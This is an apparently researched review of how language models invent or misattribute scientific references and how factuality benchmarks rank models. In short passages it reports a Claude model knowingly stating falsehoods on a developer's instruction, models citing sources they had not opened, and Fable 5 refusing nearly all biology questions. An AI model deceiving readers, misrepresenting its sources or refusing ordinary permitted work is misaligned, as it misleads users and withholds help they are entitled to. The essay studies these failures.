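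Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in an index built from two large bibliographic databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove references to anything other than academic works and clean up titles that the software had extracted badly, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

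Some references in papers from before ChatGPT also had no match, because of formatting problems or because the databases do not index everything. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the unmatched rate had risen above its earlier level, without labeling any single reference as invented. For example, if 50 in 10,000 references had no match before 2023 and 77 in 10,000 have none now, they would attribute the extra 27 to language models.

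The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

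Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published the other audit in *The Lancet*. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), they examined 2,471,758 open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, the team checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number the PubMed index gives each article.

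CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software checked each reference by retrieving the record for its identifier and comparing it with the details in the citing paper. If a mismatch remained after several filters, the software searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A work found in none of them counted as fabricated, while one found under a different identifier counted as a reference error.

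The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose quickly:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Most of the affected papers (91%) had one or two fabricated references. In a 2025 cancer-journal paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were fabricated, and all 18 were attributed to real urologists. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000 papers). Since reviews have longer reference lists, the difference per reference must be smaller.

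### Why one total is 36 times the other

The two totals look as if they measure the same thing, but the studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a sample of PubMed Central | Open-access papers in PubMed Central |
| Period of the total | 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References checked | All academic references | Only those with a PubMed identifier |
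| What they count | Rise in unmatched titles above the earlier rate | Individual references that four databases lack |
| Total | 146,932 (estimated) | 4,046 |

Preprint servers explain only a small part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were roughly 12,700 invented references in August 2025, 8,140 of them in PubMed Central. The PubMed Central figure alone is twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. Papers in Zhao's PubMed Central sample had about 51 references on average, so a rate of 0.27% comes to about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with the 51.3 that Topaz's team found at the end of 2025.

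The most likely explanation is that the *Lancet* audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier. PubMed has no identifier for an article that does not exist, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another article's identifier. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspects that this happens when software at a publisher or at PubMed Central automatically assigns the wrong article's identifier. When the software finds no similar article, the invented reference gets no identifier and the audit excludes it.

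The audit left out about 28.5 million references (23%) for this reason, or roughly 760,000 a month. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 references in August 2025 were invented. If the audit left out all of these, they would make up only about 1% of the monthly exclusions. The exclusion could therefore explain nearly all of the gap, although neither team has tested this.

Topaz's team also tried to avoid false accusations. Their system had a precision of 91% when validated on 500 records, so a few hundred of the 4,046 flagged references may be real works. They did not estimate its recall. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the report lacks "considerable details about the methods".

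The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too low or too high. They consider it conservative because they allow for misspellings and only count titles that do not exist. They also accept a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so an invented reference that other authors copy will eventually be counted as real, and they found a growing number of such entries. But anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 would inflate the estimate. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in PubMed Central's ordinary error rate would account for more than a third of the 0.27%.

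*GhostCite* (2026) reports a smaller audit of 2.2 million citations in papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 (0.12%) as potentially problematic. That rate is lower than the one Zhao and colleagues found on arXiv in August 2025, as expected for an average that includes years before ChatGPT, but far higher than the 0.004% in the *Lancet* audit. The true number of invented references is therefore probably much closer to the higher total. The *Lancet* audit is more useful for editors deciding which papers to correct, because it identifies individual references.

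### Is AI the cause?

The *Lancet* audit has little evidence on this beyond timing. It argues that models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and that papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication, so papers written with AI would appear from mid-2024. The fit is loose, since 200 days after ChatGPT's release is mid-2023. CIDRAP reports that the audit team also mentions growth in paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) and changes in which journals the archive includes.

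In an interview in Chinese, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Topaz said that the study shows the problem exists but does not establish its cause. He became interested in the problem after a journal editor questioned a reference in a commentary he had polished with a chatbot. He had checked the references himself, but the chatbot had added a paper that did not exist. Stories like this leave little doubt that AI tools put invented references into manuscripts, but they don't show how many of the 4,046 came about that way.

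Zhao and colleagues estimated how much AI-written text arXiv abstracts contain, and found that subfields with more of it also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). The same was true of individual papers. The invented references were also spread across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This is what one would expect if many authors accept a few suggestions from a chatbot without checking them. If the main cause were a small number of wholly fraudulent papers, the share with at least half unmatched should have grown more.

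This evidence is observational, and a correlation of 0.44 leaves most of the variation between subfields unexplained. Still, it is hard to think of a cause other than language models that would produce a steep rise in four archives with such different subjects and software. Paper mills aren't really a rival explanation, because they can use language models too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came about 18 months after ChatGPT's release because that was when authors started letting AI tools search for references as well as edit their prose.

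### Do real citations support their sentences?

Zhao and colleagues call invented titles the most detectable form of the problem and say that real citations that do not support the claim are more common. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, similarly told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* audit was "low-hanging fruit". Neither audit measured how often real sources fail to support the claims they are cited for, so the evidence on that comes from smaller tests of what models write.

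Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the same reports on all three questions. They gave 14 models a search tool and had each write reports, with links to sources, on 130 research questions covering varied topics. A program paired every sentence with its citation, downloaded the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. A sentence failed the last test if the page contradicted it or did not contain the facts, or if the judge was uncertain. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

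| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A model's scores in the first two columns are a poor guide to its score in the third. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked, and nearly all led to pages on the right topic, but the cited pages supported fewer than half of its sentences. A reader who clicked on a few links and skimmed the pages would probably conclude that the citations were sound.

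The rates of support may be too low because the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation of its own. Models often cite this way, but some of those sentences may have been background that the citation was not meant to cover. The researchers also reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) describes a test that is closer to science communication. Three models worked as agents on unsolved questions in biomedicine, and two judge models compared each real citation with the claim it accompanied. These are the verdicts of one judge, GLM-5.1:

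| Model | Real citations | Full support | Partial support | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4% | 39% | 57% |

With the other judge, Claude Opus 4.7, the shares of wrong papers were 8%, 13% and 65%, so the ranking was the same but the exact rates differed. Both judges read only titles and abstracts. If a claim about side effects rests on data that appear only in the body of the paper, the abstract will give it partial support at best. The true rate of full support is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

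The measured rate of unsupported citations depends as much on what is counted as on the choice of judge. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that between 50% and 90% of the answers from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. An answer is fully supported only if every statement in it is, so the failure rate is higher for answers than for statements. If each statement independently has a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with five statements has only a 17% chance of being fully supported (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

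When the better systems in these tests cited a real source, it fully supported the sentence between 40% and 80% of the time. Most of these models are no longer the latest, and newer ones may do better. People also make citation errors. Topaz's team cites systematic reviews in which about one in four references in medical journals contained an error, and *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) mentions a 1993 study with total quotation error rates above 80%. Those figures depend heavily on what counts as an error, so we can't tell from them whether models cite more or less accurately than researchers.

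### Why search fixes one problem and not the other

Models that write references from memory often invent them, because most papers are rare in the training text. In *GhostCite*, 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. The rate rose from 28% for publications from 2000 to 99% for those from 2025, as one would expect if the recent papers appeared rarely or never in the training text.

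A model with search already has the titles and addresses of real pages in its input, so it only has to copy them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links given by ten search-backed systems. It counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. Between 3% and 13% of links were invented, depending on the system, though some may have been real pages that the archive had missed. The rate was 10.7% for research agents and 4.8% for models that ran a single search. The agents' higher rate was mostly due to Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%.

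Invented links are also easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their answers. Each model's share of dead links fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

No similar lookup can check whether a source supports a claim, because a working link shows that the model had the address but not that the sentence came from that page. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who looked inside a retrieval-augmented model and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A model can write a sentence from memory or from a different document, then cite whichever result looks closest.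 It may not have opened the source either. In the study of overstatement by Singha Roy and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 usually had not.

Research agents can also introduce errors when they pass information from one component to another. In a typical design, one component searches and summarizes, another writes notes on the findings, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three such systems by comparing each component's output with its input. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences that needed a citation. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of such sentences.

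In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the errors arose in the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that nothing in its input supported. In the rest, the input contained support, but the orchestrator had relied on notes without a citation, dropped the citation, or cited only some of the sources it needed. A sentence counted as unsupported in the rates above may therefore still be true, and may even have a good source in the system's notes that the reader has no way to find. An automatic judge assigned these labels and matched human verdicts on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences (kappa 0.62).

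Models can cite less accurately when they search more. Onweller and colleagues tested two models with limits of 2 to 150 tool calls. As the limit rose, the share of sentences supported by the cited page fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers think that the models lose track of which fact came from which source. That seems plausible, but part of the drop could come from the rule that applies a citation to the sentences before it. If longer research leads to longer passages between citations, the rule will assign more sentences to each source.

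Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of another component's notes. Together, these changes led to a 5% increase in the share of claims supported by their citations, without making the reports worse in other respects.

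## Which models explain science most accurately?

The best evidence on the models people use in late 2026 comes from short factual questions, which test what a model knows but not how well it explains it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its headline scores combine six domains. Two are scientific (health, and science, engineering and mathematics), and the other four are humanities and social sciences, business, law, and software.

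Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, gives three numbers for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer costs nothing.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, which includes partial answers and refusals.

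Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). These scores imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and gives partial answers or refusals on about 9%. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so it would be wrong on only 4% of the questions even if it got none right. But its accuracy can't be much above 66%, because the top three net scores all went to settings of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them was 64. Gemini 4 therefore makes far fewer false statements than Fable 5.2, but it either can answer fewer questions correctly or more often declines questions it could answer.

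Which of the two models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. In the scoring rule by Kalai and colleagues, a wrong answer loses L points. At L = 9, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than a model that never answers. If Gemini 4 gets 50% right, and therefore about 2% wrong, it would score 50 − 9 × 2 = 32, and the two models would be roughly level at L = 3. Fable 5.2 might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated the heavier penalty.

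The hallucination rate is misleading by itself. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most of the questions.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was 4 points more accurate. The figures for these two earlier models come from an older version of the test. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it.

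Progress over the past year has been fast. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero when the test came out in November 2025. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54%, a hallucination rate of 88% and a net score of 13, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

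Newer models are not always more reliable. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score is slightly lower. It is also more likely than other recent Claude models to knowingly state a falsehood when a developer instructs it to and the falsehood seems harmless.

### Whose answer is it?

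The Fable models' scores sometimes include answers from an older model, mostly in science, because it answers when Anthropic's safeguards stop Fable from doing so. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index in place of Claude Fable 5, and most of these were science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions. Fable 5.2's scores on AA-Omniscience also include answers from a fallback model. A biology student who chooses Fable for its accuracy may therefore be reading another model's answer.

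*Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers, so it already had the trade-off seen in Fable 5.2.

Tests that use short questions also fail to detect errors of judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which experts worked on research problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Such a model could be indispensable to researchers and still give them a misleading picture of a field.

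### Errors about facts the model knows

A wrong answer does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with a benchmark called TrapQA. Its main part works as follows:

1. A program finds two scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles.
2. Gemini writes a description that fits both, then adds one fact that rules out exactly one of them.
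3. The model under test gets the description and the two names, and must choose.
4. In separate questions, the model is asked about the decisive fact for each scientist.

For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model that answers "Einstein" is wrong, even if it can correctly name who formulated the theory.

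The table shows error rates on 2,925 questions without web search. The third column covers only questions where the model had answered both separate questions correctly. For the last column, the prompt included both scientists' profiles.

| Model | All questions | Both facts known | Profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
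| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |

In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, so the true share is probably a little lower. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot and GPT slightly, while Gemini did slightly worse with it (3.15%). Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the other models' rates because Gemini helped write the questions. All of these models are older than the ones in the previous subsection.

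Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often the training text links two things. In simplified form, their theorem is:

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (frequency of shortcut link / frequency of correct link) × (confidence in shortcut answer / confidence in correct answer)

Text that links Einstein to special relativity is extremely common, and text that says Fermi did not formulate it is rare. The first ratio is therefore large, and the model answers "Einstein" despite the word "not". The proof's weak point is its assumption that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. This comes close to assuming that the model will ignore the decisive fact.

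The experiments also don't test the theorem directly, because nobody outside the companies can count the links in these models' training text. Hu and colleagues tested a simpler version, that models favor famous names, and found the opposite. With high thinking, GPT-5.2 erred on 8.2% of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and on 13.5% otherwise. They conclude that the bias concerns particular links, such as between a person and an award, and not fame in general. Their explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

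Their practical finding, which is much firmer, is that supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors, even for models that had made hundreds. Checking for uncertainty was far less useful. On answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, they measured how often a detector rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where chance is 50%. Semantic entropy, the method from the 2024 *Nature* article, scored 53%, probably because many of the wrong answers were confident. A checker that compared the answer with both profiles scored 99%.

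### Models trained further on scientific papers

Training on scientific papers might make models more accurate if their errors come from following common associations. In SciFactCheck, Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested this by comparing seven models fine-tuned for science with the general models their developers started from.

They first compared the fine-tuned models as a group with nine general ones. The table gives median scores. Cohen's d, which is unrelated to Cohen's kappa, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

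| | General | Fine-tuned | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by the survey (OpenFActScore) | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Claims supported by web search (VeriScore) | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| References that exist (CiteVal) | 0.182 | 0 | 0.22 |

The fine-tuned models did worse on all three, but the differences were small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of d = 0.15 means that a random paragraph by a general model would score higher than a random one by a fine-tuned model about 54% of the time.

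The VeriScore effect is probably smaller still. The three general models with a fine-tuned partner in this comparison averaged 0.662, 0.604 and 0.594, for a group average of 0.620. Their partners averaged 0.653, 0.629 and 0.549, for a group average of 0.610. This gives a d of about 0.04. Leaving out SciTulu-70B reproduces the published d of 0.13, and the published test statistics also fit six fine-tuned models better than seven, so the group comparison seems to have omitted that model by mistake. Including it changes the other two effects by only about 0.02.

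The individual pairs are more informative because each compares two models with the same starting point. The table gives average scores, and a positive d means the general model did better.

| General model → fine-tuned model | OpenFActScore | d | CiteVal | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.24 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.28 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 0.15 |
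| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.30 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base-32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.26 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar-8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.09 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 0.24 |
| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu-7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | −0.02 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 0.39 |
| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu-70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.00 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 0.49 |

All four models built on Qwen lost 5 to 7 points of support, while OpenScholar lost 2 and the SciTulu models essentially none. So the general claim that scientific fine-tuning makes explanations less factual rests mostly on two model families. It also rests on OpenFActScore, which agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance.

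The SciLitLLM models wrote shorter paragraphs than the Qwen models they came from (112 to 116 words, compared with 136 to 151), so the penalty for answers with few claims probably explains part of their drop. The penalty can't explain the drop in the S1-Base models, because they made more claims than their Qwen counterparts.

Length also explains most of OpenScholar's apparent advantage. OpenScholar was the only fine-tuned model to beat its general counterpart, Llama, on VeriScore (0.629 against 0.604). But its paragraphs averaged 19.2 claims against Llama's 17.8, and extra claims raise VeriScore up to a point. The share of supported claims, estimated from these averages, is about 62% or 63% for both models.

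The CiteVal score for existing references fell in all seven pairs, which makes this the most consistent result. But CiteVal also drops when a model gives fewer references. SciTulu-70B gave 2.1 per paragraph and Tulu-2-70B gave 5.1, but a rough calculation suggests that about 30% of the references existed in both cases. S1-Base-32B gave no usable references for 304 of the 2,500 concepts, compared with 3 for Qwen3-32B. CiteVal gives zero to both an empty reference list and a list of invented papers, although the empty list is better for a reader. In the S1-Base models, however, the share of references that exist also seems to have fallen.

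These results are weak evidence of what a company could achieve by training a frontier model on papers today. The models have 7 to 70 billion parameters, most of the models they were built from were released in 2024 or earlier, and the training recipes differ in several ways at once.

### Why further training might hurt

Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest several causes but tested none of them. The best known is catastrophic forgetting. Training a model on new text changes the same parameters that store what it learned before, so new material can overwrite old facts.

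The pairs offer some indirect evidence of forgetting. The four SciLitLLM and S1-Base models, which lost the most support, had continued pretraining on large collections of papers or textbooks (170 million documents for S1-Base) before they were trained on example tasks. SciTulu and OpenScholar were trained only on example tasks. SciTulu, which used about 70,000 scientific examples mixed with the general examples used for Tulu 2, lost no support. This pattern is consistent with forgetting, since longer training on a narrower range of text should overwrite more. But all four models with extra pretraining also started from Qwen, so the cause could be something about Qwen. SciLitLLM's extra pretraining also included general text, which should have limited the forgetting.

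A related explanation is that models handle new facts badly during fine-tuning. Abu Ahmad and colleagues cite experiments by Ghosal and colleagues (2024), who found that training on new knowledge increases hallucination, and by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning is a poor way to add knowledge. This explanation and forgetting have the most experimental support, although the experiments used other models and data.

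The remaining explanations are weaker:

- Scientific papers contain errors and outdated claims, and a model may learn them. This is certainly possible, but it would require checking the training papers.
- Models may repeat whatever their training text discusses most, even if it is not the consensus. This resembles the theory behind TrapQA and is equally hard to test without access to the training text.
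- Fine-tuning may teach the assertive style of papers without their content. The evidence is the small rise in wording certainty described earlier, which appeared in only four of the seven pairs.
- Models may lack the tacit knowledge that scientists acquire by working together. This is an argument about what expertise is, so experiments on fine-tuning can neither confirm nor refute it. It also applies equally to general models, which did better.

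Developers of small models could test this directly by training copies of one model on the same papers, each with a different amount of general text mixed in, and then asking each copy about facts the original model knew. If forgetting is the cause, the copies trained with more general text should retain more of those facts. This experiment would be much more informative than comparing additional finished models.

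### What size and search change

In all seven SciFactCheck comparisons within a model family, the larger model gave more references that exist. The average CiteVal score rose from 0.059 to 0.300 between the 7B and 70B versions of Tulu 2, and from 0.274 to 0.373 between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. A larger model can store more rare facts, and most paper titles are rare facts.

Support for claims, measured by OpenFActScore, hardly changed with model size (d = 0.04 across all models), and Qwen3-32B scored slightly below Qwen3-8B. A 200-word introduction to a concept mostly needs common facts, which small models have too. The larger models did better on VeriScore (d = 0.28), but both large models in that comparison were Tulu models and all the small ones were Llama or Qwen models, so the gap could reflect model family rather than size.

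Search had a mixed effect. Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, had the best CiteVal score of all 18 models (0.451) but the worst OpenFActScore (0.580). Its OpenFActScore may be low because the web contains true details that a survey article omits. But Sonar also had the lowest VeriScore (0.548), which is based on evidence from the web. Sonar made almost 26 claims per paragraph, and the search snippets seem to have supported only about half of them. It is unclear how many of the rest were false.

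OpenScholar is also search-based. Asai and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2026, designed it to retrieve passages from 45 million papers and write answers from them. Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute its VeriScore gain to this retrieval, but the length of its paragraphs is enough to explain the gain. They also used a prompt that supplied no outside text, and they do not make clear whether the model could search its collection. A poor result in SciFactCheck is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenScholar works when it can search its papers.

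TrapQA shows the effect of outside text more clearly, because adding the two profiles was the only change. However, those profiles were guaranteed to contain the answer, while search results may not contain it.

### Why there is no single ranking

The SciFactCheck scores for support, certainty and references barely correlated. A paragraph with well-supported claims was about as likely as any other to contain invented references or very assertive wording. The scores for references and support had a weak negative correlation.

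Noise in the scores may hide a real connection, and a simple formula shows by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The two scores meant to measure support have a correlation of 0.22. If we take that as the reliability of the support score and assume a reliability of 0.8 for CiteVal, a true correlation of 0.3 between them would appear as only about 0.13. The three kinds of error could therefore be moderately correlated or independent.

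Which model ranks highest depends on the metric. Qwen3-8B had the highest OpenFActScore, GPT-4o-mini the highest VeriScore and Sonar the highest CiteVal. Results for newer models also vary by measure. The GPT-5.6 models overstated fewer conclusions than Claude Opus 5.5 in the reports that Singha Roy and colleagues examined, but GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the worst hallucination rates on short questions before GPT-6 Astra replaced it.

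Readers have different needs, so an average of these scores would not help much. A patient asking about drug interactions would probably be better off with Gemini 4, which seldom gives a wrong answer, though it often gives none. A science journalist who checks every fact before publication may prefer Fable 5.2, because she loses some time on a wrong answer but has nothing to check when the model doesn't answer. If either reader already has the relevant paper, giving it to the model will probably matter more than which model they choose.

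## Why is testing on biomedicine not enough?

A model that explains medicine accurately may still make many mistakes about batteries or philosophy. Most older tests could not show this because they contain only biomedical claims. The best known is SciFact, from 2020. According to *MultiVerS* (2021), its creators took sentences in which one biomedical paper cites another, rewrote them as short claims, and checked these against the abstracts of the cited papers. Its successors SciFact-Open and HealthVer also cover only biomedicine, as does CliniFact, a dataset of clinical claims described in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026). *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023), a survey of such datasets, searched for "scientific" or "biomedical" together with phrases such as "fact checking", but used no search term for any other specific field.

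Researchers have covered more fields since 2025. Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025), in *MATTER-OF-FACT*, built a dataset on materials science. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SCIVER*, chose computer science, and Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, chose language technology. Three other datasets combine several fields: MuSciClaims by Lal, Kashi and colleagues (2025), M2-Verify by Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), and ProClaim-eval, which Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*

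| Dataset | Field | Size | Evidence | Who wrote the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (2020) | Biomedicine | 1,409 claims | Abstracts | Experts |
| Climate-FEVER (2020) | Climate | 1,535 claims | Wikipedia sentences | People, in news articles |
| COVID-Fact (2021) | COVID-19 | About 4,100 claims | Scientific articles and news media | Reddit users; software wrote the false versions |
| HealthVer (2021) | Health | 14,330 claim-evidence pairs | PubMed papers | Taken from real health queries |
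| SciFact-Open (2022) | Biomedicine | 279 claims | 500,000 abstracts | Experts |
| CoVERT (2022) | COVID-19 | 300 claims | Web pages | Twitter users |
| Matter-of-Fact (2025) | Materials science | 8,400 claims | Full papers | A model |
| SciVer (2025) | Computer science | 3,000 claims | Text, tables and charts | Experts |
| CAP (2025) | Language technology | 900 questions, over 7,000 answers | Published papers | Models |
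| MuSciClaims (2025) | Biology, chemistry, physics | 1,515 claim-figure pairs | Figures and captions | Authors of papers; annotators wrote the false versions |
| M2-Verify (2026) | Medicine and general science | 469,264 claims | Figures and captions | Models |
| ProClaim-eval (2026) | Molecular biology, astronomy, nuclear physics | 718 claims | Any papers the checker finds | Fixed sentences filled in from expert databases |

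Abu Ahmad and colleagues mention two more. ClimateCheck matches social media claims about climate change to scholarly articles, and SciNLP covers language technology and uses full papers as evidence.

Five of the six datasets from before 2025 are about biology or health. The other, Climate-FEVER, does not use scientific literature as evidence. Vinod and Erk note that each of its claims comes with five sentences from Wikipedia. The newer datasets lean towards computing, probably because the people who build them know that field best. None of the twelve datasets covers history, philosophy or sociology.

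M2-Verify is by far the largest, and only 3% of its claims are medical. But models wrote both the claims and the false versions, and experts have compared only 1,295 of the claims with their labels. Claims are easy to collect in any field. *NSF-SciFy* (2025), for example, describes 2.8 million claims from the abstracts of US research grants. Reliable verdicts are much scarcer because whoever checks a claim has to know the subject.

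Most of these datasets also test checkers rather than the models that write explanations. CAP is the only dataset in the table that contains models' answers to questions, and it labels their factual accuracy only as yes or no. A checker that does well on sentences from papers, or on sentences with one word reversed, may do worse on the vaguer claims in a chatbot's explanation.

### Why biomedicine came first

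Biomedicine has PubMed, a free index run by the US National Library of Medicine that usually shows a paper's abstract even if the paper is behind a paywall. The checker in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (Wang, Ma and Ni, 2026) relies on PubMed. It breaks a claim into keywords, joins them with "AND" or "OR", and reads the titles and abstracts of up to five papers per search. It doesn't use full texts because they are long and not always available.

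Abstracts are often enough for checking a claim in medicine because of how researchers report clinical trials. Many journals require abstracts with separate headings for methods and results, and researchers name a trial's outcome in advance. Doctors also learn to divide a clinical question into the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. A claim that a drug lowers blood pressure has the same parts, so a checker can compare each one with the abstract.

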